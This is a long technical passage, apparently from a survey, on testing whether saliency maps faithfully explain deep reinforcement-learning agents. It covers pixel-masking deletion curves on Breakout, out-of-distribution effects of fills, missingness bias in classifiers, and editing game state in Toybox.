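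Measuring immediate changes in action is therefore much better than chance but misses some of what the robot needs to succeed. The comparison somewhat favors the outcome-based ranking, because the test measures the same thing the ranking was computed from. That ranking also requires many runs. With five phases there are 20 blocks, and the 128 random orders that Kim and Park sampled require 2,688 runs per task. A simpler outcome-based ranking, which hides one block at a time, scored 0.780, which was not clearly different from 0.810.

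The robot runs also show how errors spread. When Kim and Park hid early inputs that later inputs could partly replace, the average distance between the robot's hand and its original path grew from 2.4 to 10.5 cm. Yet in 62.5% of these cases, the later input helped the robot complete the task without bringing it back to that path. A test that compares actions with the original ones would count such a run as a failure, but a test based on outcomes would not.

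### Helmboldt's Breakout experiment

Helmboldt trained two agents with double DQN, a version of DQN designed to overestimate Q-values less. The agents had the same network and settings, but only one received a signal during training that losing a life ends the game. That agent scored 380 on average, and the other scored 38.

The experiment compared eight kinds of map, four of which have not been described yet. Grad-CAM uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, so its maps are coarse. Guided Grad-CAM sharpens them with a plain gradient map. The two versions of LIME divide the frame into superpixels with different algorithms, Quickshift and Felzenszwalb. LIME and RISE hide the same positions in all four frames when they make their maps.

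Helmboldt replaced up to 10% of the pixels with black, the color of Breakout's background. The program launched a new ball automatically after each lost life, so an agent could not get stuck waiting. The main result for each map was the percentage of pixels removed when the agent first fell below 5% of its original score. Helmboldt chose this threshold because it roughly matches random play for the stronger agent. With each brick counted as one point, that agent scored 100, while random play scored 5 or less in 99% of 1,000 episodes.

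| Map | Weaker agent | Stronger agent | What the map removed for the stronger agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.3% | 0.5% | The ball and a few pixels of the paddle |
| RISE | 1.2% | 1.4% | A patch of bricks on the right |
| LIME, Quickshift | Never | 1.4% | A horizontal strip of bricks |
| Plain gradients | 1.4% | 1.5% | The ball in some frames, a few pixels of the lower bricks |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 1.6% | 2.4% | Small areas, sometimes with the ball or paddle |
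| Grad-CAM | Never | 2.7% | Large patches, sometimes with the ball or paddle |
| LIME, Felzenszwalb | 2.0% | 4.6% | Horizontal strips of bricks |
| SmoothGrad | Never | Never | Mostly empty background |

LRP's result for the stronger agent is the most convincing. Removing 0.5% of an 84-by-84 frame, or about 35 pixels, was enough to hide the ball in every frame, and the score stayed below the threshold at every higher percentage. An agent predictably fails at Breakout when it can't see the ball, but the result confirms that LRP found the ball.

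The order of the other methods is much less certain. Helmboldt played only one episode per map and percentage, so a single unlucky game can put a curve below the threshold early. RISE first crossed the threshold at 1.4% but stayed below it only from 4.6%. Plain gradients crossed at 1.5% and mostly stayed below from 4%, while Quickshift crossed at 1.4% and settled just under the threshold at about 4%. RISE therefore ranks ahead of plain gradients by first crossing, but not by where the curves settle.

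The weaker agent's results are even noisier. Its Grad-CAM map always marked the same few rows at the top of the frame, which have no role in the game. Blacking them out should have had almost no effect, but the score ranged from 32% to 200% of the original. Helmboldt suggests that even small changes to the input can make this agent play much better or worse. Also, 5% of this agent's original score is only about two points, so one lucky hit could decide whether a curve crosses the threshold.

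SmoothGrad failed partly because the test masks pixels by painting them black. Helmboldt suspects that SmoothGrad's maps marked the empty area below the bricks because the noise it adds to the frame puts bright specks there, and the network responds to them. That area was already black, so masking it changed nothing. The agent may be sensitive to objects appearing there, but this test could not have detected that.

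The experiment also has no random ranking, so it does not show how much removing a random 1% or 2% of the pixels would hurt performance. It covers one game, one fill and two agents trained with the same algorithm. By comparison, *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026), which tests robots with faulty cameras, pools 450 episodes for each condition.

### Why did removing bricks ruin play?

When Helmboldt removed 1.4% of the pixels according to the Quickshift version of LIME, this hid a strip of bricks in the middle of the wall from the stronger agent. The ball and the paddle were still fully visible, but the agent's score fell to about 5% of the original. RISE and the other version of LIME also ruined its play by removing bricks, a change that would hardly affect a human player.

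Helmboldt concludes that the agents use these bricks as reference points. This is plausible, since the wall shows where the ball will bounce. Masking hides the bricks from the agent but leaves them in the game, so the ball bounces off what looks like empty space. This would mislead an agent that uses the wall to predict the ball's path.

The other explanation is that the frame is unfamiliar to the agent. The ball normally removes bricks one at a time, so a wall with a clean strip missing from its middle is probably rare in training. The network might respond badly to such a frame even if it had never relied on the missing bricks.

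The stronger agent hits about 100 bricks in an episode, so it must often play well after many of them have gone. This is a reason to doubt the simplest version of the landmark explanation, although the agent could still use whichever bricks remain. The agreement between LIME and RISE is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both would mark the same bricks whether the agent needed them or was merely disrupted by the gap.

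Other experiments on Breakout give conflicting evidence about whether the bricks matter. Beylier and colleagues found that DQN-type agents lost nearly all their reward when the bricks changed color, which supports the view that they do. But when Blüml and colleagues turned all the bricks red, their DQN's score went from 123 to 144 and their PPO agent's from 391 to 413, both within the margin of error. Atari agents usually see only shades of gray, so the results may differ because one color change altered the brightness more than the other.

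When Blüml and colleagues instead turned the paddle and ball red, both agents' scores fell to 4. Every object was still visible and in its usual place, so an agent's score can collapse only because a frame looks different.

Removing an equally large strip elsewhere would not settle the question. LIME and RISE highlighted these bricks because hiding them had a large effect, so removing a random strip would probably do less harm under either explanation. A better control is to remove the same bricks while keeping the frame ordinary. The tester could save positions from the agent's own games in which the ball has already destroyed those bricks, then let the agent continue from there without masking. If it played well, it would not need the bricks, and the strange frame would be the likely cause of its poor play under masking. If it played much worse than from similar positions with the bricks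 in place, the landmark explanation would gain support. Positions that differ only in those bricks would be hard to find.

Another option is to mirror a partly destroyed wall, as *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey et al., 2019) did. A mirrored wall still looks ordinary, but any landmarks are in the wrong place, so an agent that used them should make systematic errors.

Changing the game itself can be informative, as Blüml and colleagues' work on Pong shows. Saliency maps for Pong agents mark the ball and both paddles, which suggests that the agents follow the ball. Blüml and colleagues edited the game's memory so that the opponent stood still whenever the ball was moving toward the agent. This makes the game easier, but their DQN's score fell from 19 to −15, on a scale from −21 to 21. The agent had been using the opponent's position to estimate the ball's height. A motionless opponent looks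 normal in any single frame, so strange-looking frames are unlikely to explain the drop. A similar edit in Breakout could delete the strip of bricks from the game as well as from the screen. The frame would look as odd as before, but the ball would pass through the gap, so we could tell whether invisible bricks had caused the trouble.

### Playing with only the important pixels

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, ran the reverse test, which keeps the important pixels and hides the rest. Their self-supervised interpretable network, or SSINet, learns to draw a mask for each frame while the agent's own weights stay frozen. It trains on 50,000 recorded states and minimizes

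$$L = \sum_i \left( \frac{1}{2} \big\| \pi(m_i \odot s_i) - \pi(s_i) \big\|_2^2 + \alpha \| m_i \|_1 \right)$$

where $s_i$ is a recorded state and $m_i$ is its mask, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (fully visible). The first term penalizes any change in the agent's action, and the second penalizes visible pixels. A larger $\alpha$ gives a smaller mask. Shi and colleagues call the frozen agent acting on these masked frames the mask policy.

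Shi and colleagues tested their method in several Atari games and in Duckietown, a driving simulator in which a small car has to stay in its lane. The agent learned on one map and then drove on ten, with 15 episodes per map. The mask policy earned a higher average return than the original agent on nine of the ten maps. They conclude that the masks keep the information relevant to the task and filter out the rest.

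That is good evidence that the visible pixels are enough for driving, but weaker evidence of faithfulness. If scenery on an unfamiliar map distracts the agent and makes it drive badly, a faithful saliency map should mark that scenery. A mask that hides it improves the driving but no longer explains what the original agent did. To explain the original agent, a mask policy should match its return, including its failures, instead of beating it.

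The mask may also pass information to the agent. SSINet receives the whole frame and learns whatever pattern of light and dark leads to the right action, so the agent might respond to the shape of the mask as well as to the pixels it leaves visible. However, the return depended on whether the masks kept sensible features. Shi and colleagues marked the lane lines by hand and measured the share of the lines each mask kept and the share of the background it removed. The squared correlation between the product of these two shares and the return was 0.50 to 0.76 on the four maps they analyzed.

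The fill also caused a problem in Tennis, where some important features are black, so multiplying them by a mask has no effect. Shi and colleagues had to brighten every pixel slightly before using the method. In a separate comparison, they trained new agents on masked frames. This tests whether an agent can learn from the visible pixels, not whether the original agent used them.

### Taking away control instead of pixels

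*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) avoids masked frames entirely. It looks for the time steps at which the agent's choices matter. A second network, the mask net, observes the game and at each step either lets the agent act or replaces its action with a different one chosen at random. The mask net learns to randomize as many steps as possible while keeping the expected return close to the original. The critical steps are those at which it leaves the agent in control.

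In Pong, these are mostly the steps when the ball is approaching the agent's paddle. Across ten games, with 500 rounds each, replacing the agent's actions at the other steps with random ones changed the average return by a mean of 5.17% and a maximum of 14.98%.

To test the ranking of steps, Cheng and colleagues replayed recorded games up to the stretch with the most critical steps, made the agent act randomly there and then returned control to it. In all ten games, randomizing the steps StateMask selected changed the return more than randomizing those selected by three other methods. They also attacked a Pong agent at the 10% of steps ranked highest. This reduced its winning rate by 85 percentage points with StateMask's ranking, but by only 0.4 points with a ranking by state value, which can be high even when the next action hardly matters.

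StateMask has an advantage in these tests because both the method and the tests randomize actions, much as occlusion maps have an advantage in a deletion test. Cheng and colleagues also note that the method can miss important steps if a good decision and a bad one in the same episode cancel out. Although the agent always sees true frames, random actions can still lead it into unfamiliar situations.

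StateMask shows when the agent's decisions matter but not which pixels they depend on. One could combine the two approaches by masking pixels only at the critical steps. This would focus the test on decisions that affect the return and require fewer maps per episode.

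## Whether masked frames fall outside the training distribution

When masking part of a frame lowers an agent's output, the agent may have lost information it was using, or the masked frame may be out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the inputs the network was trained on. Both explanations are possible for every deletion and insertion curve, as they are for the Breakout agent's collapse without its strip of bricks.

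### Splitting a drop into two parts

Let $f(s)$ be the recorded output for the intact frame and $f(s_k)$ the output after $k$ batches of pixels have gone. Let $\bar f_k$ be the agent's average output over all real frames that match $s$ at the pixels still visible. The measured drop is then

$$f(s) - f(s_k) = \underbrace{f(s) - \bar f_k}_{\text{information lost}} + \underbrace{\bar f_k - f(s_k)}_{\text{effect of the fill}}$$

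Suppose an agent moves right with probability 0.88 when the ball is on the right and 0.12 when it is on the left, and both happen equally often. If nothing else on the screen reveals where the ball is, hiding it should bring the probability to the average, 0.50. If the network outputs 0.10 instead, the tester sees only the total drop of 0.78 from 0.88, of which 0.38 comes from the lost information and 0.40 from the fill.

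The fill can change the network's output even when the masked frame resembles those seen in training. The Seaquest agent that stayed at the surface when half of its oxygen bar was missing was responding normally to a false oxygen reading. A masked frame can also be so unlike the training frames that nothing in training determined what the output should be. Both cases distort the curve, but only the second is a problem of distribution.

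In the linear models of Picard and colleagues, the best removal order changes with the fill. This can't be a special reaction to strange combinations of pixels, because a weighted sum responds to each pixel in the same way whatever the rest of the frame looks like. The choice of fill would therefore still matter even if it kept every frame similar to the training frames.

Evidence from real agents also suggests that the unfamiliarity of masked frames affects Q-values. Huber and colleagues rewarded their agents with the change in the game's score. Because the score never falls in Breakout or Space Invaders, no situation in either game can have a negative expected return. But with a noise fill and a random ranking, the Q-value, measured relative to its intact value, averaged below zero in both games. The most likely explanation is that the noisy frames lie in a region where training did not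 constrain the Q-values. Lost information cannot explain the result, because an average over real frames could not be negative if the agent's estimates were roughly right. The agent also cannot have mistaken the noise for a real but unfavorable situation. This argument does not apply to the black fill, where the averages were positive.

### The training distribution of an agent

A classifier usually has a fixed training set. An agent collects its own data, and what it sees depends on how it plays. A beginner at Breakout rarely sees a wall with a tunnel through it, and an expert rarely sees a nearly full wall with one life left. If $d_{\pi_i}(s)$ is how often the policy after update $i$ meets frame stack $s$, the training distribution over $N$ updates is roughly

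$$p_{\text{train}}(s) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} d_{\pi_i}(s)$$

This average counts old and recent frames equally, but as an agent improves, it can adapt to the frames an expert meets and get worse at those from its early play. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021) had to account for this shift to detect unusual frames during training, so they kept re-estimating what counted as normal from a moving window of recent frames. For a finished agent, frames from its final policy are probably the best reference, with earlier frames as a second one if the tester still has them.

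A masked frame should count as outside the training distribution if it differs from real frames in ways that the network responds to. Novelty alone is not a useful standard, because a frame stack contains so many numbers that most stacks are new in some detail, and the agent still handles them.

### Why agents may react differently from classifiers

Image classifiers train on large collections of photographs in which some objects are cut off, in shadow or behind other things, so they get some practice with missing parts. An Atari agent may train on millions of frames, but they show the same layout and the same few objects, so it has little reason to learn what to do when half a paddle is missing.

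The simplicity of these screens can also keep masked frames in distribution. Painting the Breakout ball black produces a frame that the agent has seen often in training, because the ball is also absent between losing a life and launching the next one. The masked frame still misleads the agent, because the right move when the ball is absent is to launch one, while a ball in flight calls for a different move.

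A stack of frames can fall outside the training distribution even when each frame looks ordinary on its own. If the same mask covers the ball's latest position in every frame, the ball may cross the first three frames and then vanish in mid-flight, which never happens in play. A test for out-of-distribution inputs therefore has to examine the whole stack.

For agents with memory, the question is whether the frame and memory together are out of distribution, not just the frame stack. Greydanus and colleagues write the policy of their agents as $\pi(I_{1:t})$, a function of every frame from the start of the episode to the present. If the tester masks only the current frame, the agent combines an empty screen with a memory of a ball that was there a moment ago. Masking the earlier frames as well avoids this contradiction but gradually fills the memory with values that may never arise in normal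 play.

Q-values and state values, unlike probabilities, are unbounded. The last layer of a DQN is a plain weighted sum, so unusual activity in the layer before it can produce estimates outside the range of returns possible in the game, such as the negative Q-values in Huber and colleagues' benchmark. Curves based on Q-values are therefore more prone to unrealistic values than curves based on probabilities, although a saturated probability can hide equally erratic activity in the network.

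### Missingness bias in image classifiers

Most of the direct evidence comes from photographs. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16-by-16-pixel patches and tracked the predictions of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. They use "missingness bias" for errors caused by the masked area itself rather than by what remains visible. In one example, the network classified a partly masked flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. Across many images, its predictions drifted toward a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Once a quarter of the image was black, the predictions had little to do with the original content.

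The most important result for deletion curves is that ResNet-50 changed its predictions quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first. If the network had only been losing information, removing those patches should have made little difference.

The bias also kept the test from distinguishing between maps. Jain and colleagues removed the top-ranked patches according to four LIME maps: one made for the network under test, one for the same kind of network trained from a different random start, one for a different kind of network and one filled with random scores. With all four maps, removing patches changed ResNet-50's predictions at about the same rate. In a vision transformer, where the tester can drop patches without a fill, the network's own map clearly did best and the random map had little effect.

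This is strong evidence that blacking out patches can ruin a test, but the size of the effect may not carry over to Atari, because black squares, which are rare in photographs, are normal in Breakout. "Crossword puzzle" is also one of ResNet-50's classes, so a grid of black squares is some real evidence for that answer. A game agent has no such class, so a similar bias would appear as a preference for some joystick move, which is harder to notice.

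### How far the masked images are from the training data

Picard and colleagues measured how strange masked images are along whole curves, using ResNet-50 and ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They first checked how much the results depend on the fill, testing 11 fills that included constant colors, noise, shuffled pixels and changes to the image's frequency components. For deletion, they ranked over 15 saliency methods on more than 2,000 images, and the ranking changed greatly with the fill. The ranking for insertion, based on 14,000 maps, was much more stable.

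To see why, they computed an OOD score for the image at each step. The score is the distance to the nearest training image, measured in the network's own features:

$$D(x) = \min_j \| \phi(x) - \phi(x_j) \|$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the list of activations in a late layer of the network, and $x_j$ runs over the training images. Two photographs of dogs can be far apart in pixels but close together in these features, so this score is better suited than a pixel comparison to judging whether a masked frame falls outside the training distribution.

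About 80% of the insertion score came from images that were strongly out of distribution, while about 80% of the deletion score came from images that were not. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of fill. Picard and colleagues argue that it mostly rewards maps that bring the image into distribution in as few steps as possible, and that the same maps do this well for many fills. If they are right, the stable ranking across fills is not evidence of reliability.

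The 80% figures need careful interpretation because the area under a curve comes mainly from steps where the output is high. In deletion these are the early steps, when the image is nearly intact, so a large share of the area necessarily comes from familiar images. That share does not show at which steps the methods differ. For insertion, a large area on strange images means that the network already gave the original class a high score there, so it was recognizing something despite the missing pixels. A large distance is a reason for caution, but it does not prove that the output is meaningless.

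Other versions of the test did no better. With a vision transformer, deletion was just as unstable, and insertion became somewhat unstable too. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, which Blücher and colleagues had proposed as a remedy, still gave rankings that depended on the fill. Picard and colleagues suspect that the earlier success came from testing only fills that remove little information.

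They measured how much information a fill removes by the average size of the network's logits after filling, with smaller logits counting as better removal. Using this measure and the OOD score, they found a trade-off between removing information and staying close to the training data. Some fills kept a good deal of content by this standard, and the network sometimes assigned high confidence to a class even when the image consisted only of fill.

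#### A fill made for one network

To improve on this trade-off, Picard and colleagues construct a separate fill for each network. They start from the average strength of each spatial frequency in the dataset, keep these strengths fixed and adjust only the phases, which determine where edges and shapes appear. The optimization looks for the phases $\varphi$ that make the activations in the network's second-to-last layer as small as possible:

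$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \left\| f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big) \right\|_2^2$$

Here $r$ contains the fixed strengths, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns frequencies back into an image, and $f_\ell$ is the network up to its second-to-last layer. If the activations reach zero, only the last layer's constant terms contribute to the output. The resulting images look very different from one network to another, and they balanced removal and familiarity better than the other fills.

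Part of this success follows from the design. Zero activations leave only the constant terms in the logits, which is close to what scores well on the removal measure. They also limit the OOD score, since an image whose activations are all zero can be no further from the training data than zero is from the nearest training activation vector. A more independent test would be whether masks of equal size over irrelevant regions leave the output unchanged.

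Using this fill for an agent would also require a different definition of "no information." A classifier given no information should favor no class, whereas an agent should output its average state value and its average mix of actions, which are not necessarily near zero. If every activation in a DQN's second-to-last layer were zero, the Q-values would equal the constant terms of the last layer, which could favor one action or lie far from a typical return. One could instead optimize the fill to produce the average activations from recorded play. Picard and colleagues tested only image classifiers.

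### What the random seed contributes

Hooker and colleagues, who introduced remove-and-retrain, argued that one cannot tell whether a drop comes from distribution shift or from lost information. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) dispute this usual statement of the confound in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that for one trained network the cause is unambiguous, because the tester replaced the features and the output changed. Training on masked inputs might have led to a different response, but it would also have produced a different network.

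Their own objection is that people expect a map to reflect what the network learned from data, but on inputs unlike the data, the output depends heavily on things nobody wants explained, such as the random initial weights. They give the example of a network that learns the sentiment of single words and then receives a blank marker in place of the word. The marker never appeared in training, so the network's output for it depends largely on the initial weights, yet every importance score for this network is a comparison against that output.

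They support this with experiments on text classifiers, training ten networks from different random seeds for each setting. When they replaced random words, accuracy fell by over 10 percentage points more with some replacements than with others. They then trained new networks on both full and partly blanked texts. These networks were up to 22.9 points more accurate on blanked texts, and the choice of replacement hardly affected their accuracy. Their accuracy on normal texts was only 0.7 points lower on average.

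The retrained networks also appeared harder to explain. Under one search method, removing the most important words lowered confidence by up to 24 points less than before. Hase and colleagues conclude that strange inputs had made the earlier scores look better, because such inputs make it easier to find a set of words whose removal pushes confidence to an extreme. This is plausible, but by their own argument the comparison is between different networks. The retrained networks may also have learned to need fewer words, in which case part of the change is real.

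The argument suggests a simple experiment, which is to compare two agents that were trained from different seeds but play equally well and choose the same actions on real frames. If their outputs diverge sharply on the same masked frames, the curves depend partly on the seed. Some of the divergence could still reflect a real difference in which objects the agents rely on.

### Is it legitimate to test a network on strange inputs?

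Some researchers would not regard the distribution shift as a flaw. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) treat a network as a physical system whose inputs cause its output. They argue that to find out what an input does, one should change it and hold the others fixed, even if that combination never occurs in nature. They write about Shapley values, which average each feature's contribution over all orders of adding features.

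They illustrate the alternative with a function that ignores one of its two inputs:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$$

Suppose a function returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, where both inputs are 0 or 1 and are always equal in the data. When both are 1, the credit each input gets depends on how unknown inputs are filled in. If they take values consistent with the known ones, knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$, so each input gets 0.25. If they take values from the data regardless of the known ones, $x_1$ gets 0.5 and $x_2$ gets 0. Only the second answer describes the function, but computing it requires evaluating the function on (1, 0) or (0, 1), which never occur in the data.

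Something similar can happen in Breakout. The score goes up when bricks disappear, so the score display and the wall carry overlapping information. An agent might look only at the wall, in which case changing the display would have no effect on the agent. Using only frames in which the display and the wall agree would still give the display some of the credit.

The example also shows that the split between lost information and the effect of the fill assumes the network can use whatever information remains in the frame. Masking $x_1$ while $x_2$ remains visible loses no information, so the formula attributes the entire drop to the fill, even though $x_1$ is the only input the function uses. The split measures lost information by what an ideal observer could still infer from the frame. A network that never learned to use the backup cue will do worse than that observer even if the fill does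 not disturb it.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that whether an explanation should be true to the model or to the data depends on its purpose. For an applicant whom a bank's model has rejected, it should be true to the model. In their test on loan data, changing each applicant's top-ranked features to the average value lowered the predicted risk of default much more when the ranking ignored correlations between features than when it respected them. A researcher studying gene activity cares more about the biology than about any one model, so the explanation should be true to the data. In a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, rankings that respected correlations found more of the 40.

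The loan result is less independent than it seems, because replacing features with their average resembles the calculation that produced the winning ranking. The general advice is still sound, and most uses of saliency maps for agents fall on the "true to the model" side. Someone who wants to know what a Breakout agent's network computes should therefore accept unusual frames.

There are also good arguments against testing a model on unrealistic inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites work by Aas and colleagues, who argue that impossible inputs can lead to implausibly large importance scores when features are strongly correlated, as neighboring pixels are. In *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) give the example of a classifier that tends to answer "dog" whenever an image contains many random black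 pixels, which would distort the explanation of any dog photograph. They also cite an experiment in which Slack and colleagues altered a model's explanations at will by changing the model only on inputs that do not occur in the data. Restricting the test to realistic inputs does not fully solve these problems. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that this restriction requires an additional model of how the features depend on one another, and Yeh and colleagues show that the resulting explanations can still be manipulated.

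Two agents' networks could choose the same action on every frame that occurs in play and still have completely different deletion curves. This is a correct result for a tester studying the networks as functions, since the functions do differ, but it is irrelevant and misleading to one who wants to know why an agent moved left in a real game. Most papers that use these curves for agents try to explain actual play, so the distribution problem affects them.

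The causal argument also gives only limited support to black or gray fills, because Janzing and colleagues draw the replacement values from real data and do not discuss masks on images. The closest equivalent for a game would be to paste in the same region from another recorded frame, chosen without regard to the rest of the screen. The resulting scene could be impossible in the game, but each part would come from a frame the agent has seen.

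### Has anyone measured the distance for agents?

No published study appears to have measured how far saliency-masked frames are from an agent's training frames. The closest work is that of Zhang and colleagues, who tried to detect other unusual inputs. They trained PPO agents on six Atari games and took the 512 activations in the second-to-last layer of the policy network, which they compressed to 50 numbers. For each action $c$, they estimated the mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$ of these features over ordinary frames. The score of a new frame is its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest action's cluster:

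$$M(s) = \min_c\, (\phi(s) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma_c^{-1} (\phi(s) - \mu_c)$$

This distance counts a deviation as large if the features rarely vary that much in that direction. A robust version estimates the mean and covariance from the most tightly clustered part of the data, so that a few outliers have less influence. Half of the test frames were unusual, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. These are some of the detection accuracies, in percent:

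| Agent's game | Unusual frames | Standard distance | Robust distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Weak random noise | 51.6 | 63.2 |
| Breakout | Tiny adversarial change | 88.3 | 90.8 |
| Breakout | Space Invaders screens | 50.3 | 89.0 |
| Asterix | Space Invaders screens | 49.4 | 46.4 |
| Fishing Derby | Tutankham screens | 50.4 | 62.0 |
| Tutankham | Enduro screens | 99.1 | 94.9 |

The standard distance often failed to flag screens from an entirely different game. A short distance is therefore poor evidence that a masked frame is familiar, at least until the tester has shown that the measure can detect obviously strange frames. The cut-off may cause some of these failures. Zhang and colleagues derived it by assuming that the features follow a normal distribution. If they don't, nearly all frames can fall on the same side of the cut-off, even when unusual frames have larger distances.

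The table also shows that keeping pixel changes small doesn't guarantee that a frame stays within the training distribution. The adversarial changes, which an algorithm designs to make the agent choose its worst action, are tiny, but the distance detected them far more reliably than it detected screens from another game. This matters for the test proposed in *EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023). *EvalAttAI* argues that replaced pixels create sharp contrasts that the network never learned to process, so it instead adds a faint copy of the saliency map to the image and measures the loss of accuracy. The pixels change little, but a faint gradient map is close to an adversarial change, so the result may still be unlike the frames the network was trained on. The test also gives gradient maps an obvious advantage.

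More recent work on agents has other aims. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) uses Mahalanobis distance on states and transitions rather than on a network's internal features. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (2026) uses the distance to decide when a conventional controller should take over from a trained agent.

### Checks a tester can run

No single measurement establishes whether masked frames fall outside the training distribution, so a tester should combine several. All of those below use the trained agent without changing it, and most need little beyond the recorded frames.

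The easiest check is a random ranking that shuffles whole patches and removes the same area at each step as the map's ranking. If random removal lowers the output about as fast as removal guided by the map, as it did for ResNet-50, the curve is little evidence of the map's quality. A clear gap between the two is encouraging, but the fill could still be especially disruptive next to important objects.

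Both curves already include the fully masked frame, which is also informative. It contains no information about the current state, so the agent's output should be close to its average over recorded play. If an agent moves right 30% of the time but gives that action a probability of 95% on the fully masked frame, the fill itself is raising the probability. Q-values can be checked for impossible numbers, such as negative values in a game without penalties. Huber and colleagues' agents sometimes valued the fully masked frame above the intact one, which is suspicious but possible if the intact frame showed a bad position.

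Masking irrelevant regions tests the fill more directly, provided the tester can identify those regions without the map. One way is to replace a region with real content from other frames, such as different digits in the score display. If the agent's output hardly changes for any of the real replacements but drops when the same region turns gray, the gray fill caused the drop. The masks should be the same size as those in the deletion test and about as close to the ball or paddle, because a network may react more strongly to edges near them.

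For the distance check, the tester records perhaps 10,000 frame stacks from the final policy and stores the 512 activations for each. The tester then measures the distance from each masked frame on a curve to its nearest neighbor in this collection, and does the same for intact frames as a comparison. The intact frames must come from other episodes, because consecutive frames are nearly identical and would make normal distances look too small. A masked frame whose distance exceeds that of 99% of intact frames has clearly unusual activations. For 1,000 curves of 84 steps, this takes 840 million comparisons, which a graphics processor can do quickly.

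Zhang and colleagues' results suggest testing the measure on screens from another game first. If it fails to flag them, features from an earlier layer may work better, because the last layers may discard differences that do not affect which action the agent usually chooses. For an agent with memory, the features should come from a layer after the memory.

The same check could help explain the agent's collapse when the strip of Breakout bricks is missing. If frames without the strip were no further from the collection than real frames with half-destroyed walls, unfamiliarity would be a less likely cause. If they were much further away, the collapse would be weak evidence that the agent used those bricks as landmarks.

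## Removing information while keeping the frame plausible

When masked frames differ too much from the training frames, a tester can try to hide the same information in a way that leaves the frame looking normal. Without retraining the agent, the tester can change the game itself, have a generative model redraw the hidden part, or average the agent's output over realistic frames. The tester can also keep the masked frames but give less weight to the agent's output on those that look abnormal.

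### Changing the game instead of the pixels

An Atari game keeps the positions of its objects in memory and draws the screen from this game state. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen describe the agent and the game as a causal chain:

$$\text{game state} \rightarrow \text{pixels} \rightarrow \text{logits} \rightarrow \text{action}$$

A saliency method edits pixels after the game has rendered them, so it can produce a frame the game would never render. Editing the game state instead lets the game render the new frame itself, so every object keeps its proper shape and color. State edits can still change too much. Moving a tunnel in a Breakout wall leaves a tunnel to study, but teleporting the player's character may change several relevant things at once.

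Only three of the 46 saliency-based claims that Atrey and colleagues reviewed came with an experiment. In one of these, Annasamy and Sycara suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorized its route, so they placed an extra pellet right beside that route. The agent went past without eating it.

Atrey and colleagues ran their own tests on A2C agents they trained to play Breakout and Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. They used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets experimenters set any part of the game state. They made separate saliency maps with gradients, with blur and by masking whole objects.

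In Breakout, the saliency maps highlighted the area around a tunnel in the wall, which suggested that the agent aims at tunnels. If so, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the tunnel moves. But the highlight faded when the researchers shifted the wall left and grew stronger when they shifted it right. Mirroring the ball and paddle along with the wall did not restore the original pattern either. They conclude that the highlight depends on the tunnel's location, not just its presence.

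This is good evidence against the general claim, but the agent could still aim at the tunnels it usually digs. An agent that always digs on the same side has rarely seen a tunnel on the other side, so the altered game may be new to it even though every pixel is legitimate. The test also compares saliency maps with each other and does not record where the agent sends the ball, so the saliency method could be at fault.

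The Amidar test did measure how the agent played. The maps highlighted the score display almost as strongly as the player's character, possibly because the agent uses the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues changed only the displayed score, in four ways: resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, or starting it at 3,000 and counting down. They averaged 50 runs of 1,000 steps for each change. All four changes affected the reward, usually because the agent died early, but the maps highlighted the display about as strongly as before.

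The maps therefore correctly showed that the display matters to this agent, but not how the agent uses it or which changes would reduce its reward. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from −0.10 to 0.29 across the three kinds of map. For object masking, all but one of the four correlations are described as insignificant in the paper's text, but three have very small p-values in its table. The correlations are weak in any case, and may partly be an artifact of setting saliency to zero after the agent died. Some of the lost reward may also come from the agent's unfamiliarity with a score that counts down, which never occurs in normal play.

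The last claim was that enemies become more salient as they approach, which would suggest that the agent monitors possible collisions. The blur method seemed to support this in ordinary play, where saliency fell with distance for all five enemies (correlations between −0.19 and −0.32). When the experimenters moved the enemies, the correlation was still significant for only one of the five, at −0.13. Something else that varies with distance may have produced the original pattern, although the second test also had smaller samples for some enemies.

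A tester could build a deletion curve in the same way, by ranking objects by saliency, deleting them from the game state in that order and redrawing all four frames after each deletion. This would avoid gray squares and half-erased objects. But the method would rank objects instead of pixels, and it requires a game with an editable state. Some objects, such as the maze, cannot be deleted. An Amidar board without enemies could also be as new to the agent as a black square, so the tester would still have to check how far the edited frames are from the training frames. Atrey and colleagues add that repeated changes would not work well for agents with memory.

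### Redrawing the missing part

When the game state is inaccessible, a generative model trained on real frames can fill the hidden region with content that fits the rest of the frame. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* cites related work by Olson and colleagues, who used a generative model to create altered Atari frames in which the agent would choose a different action.

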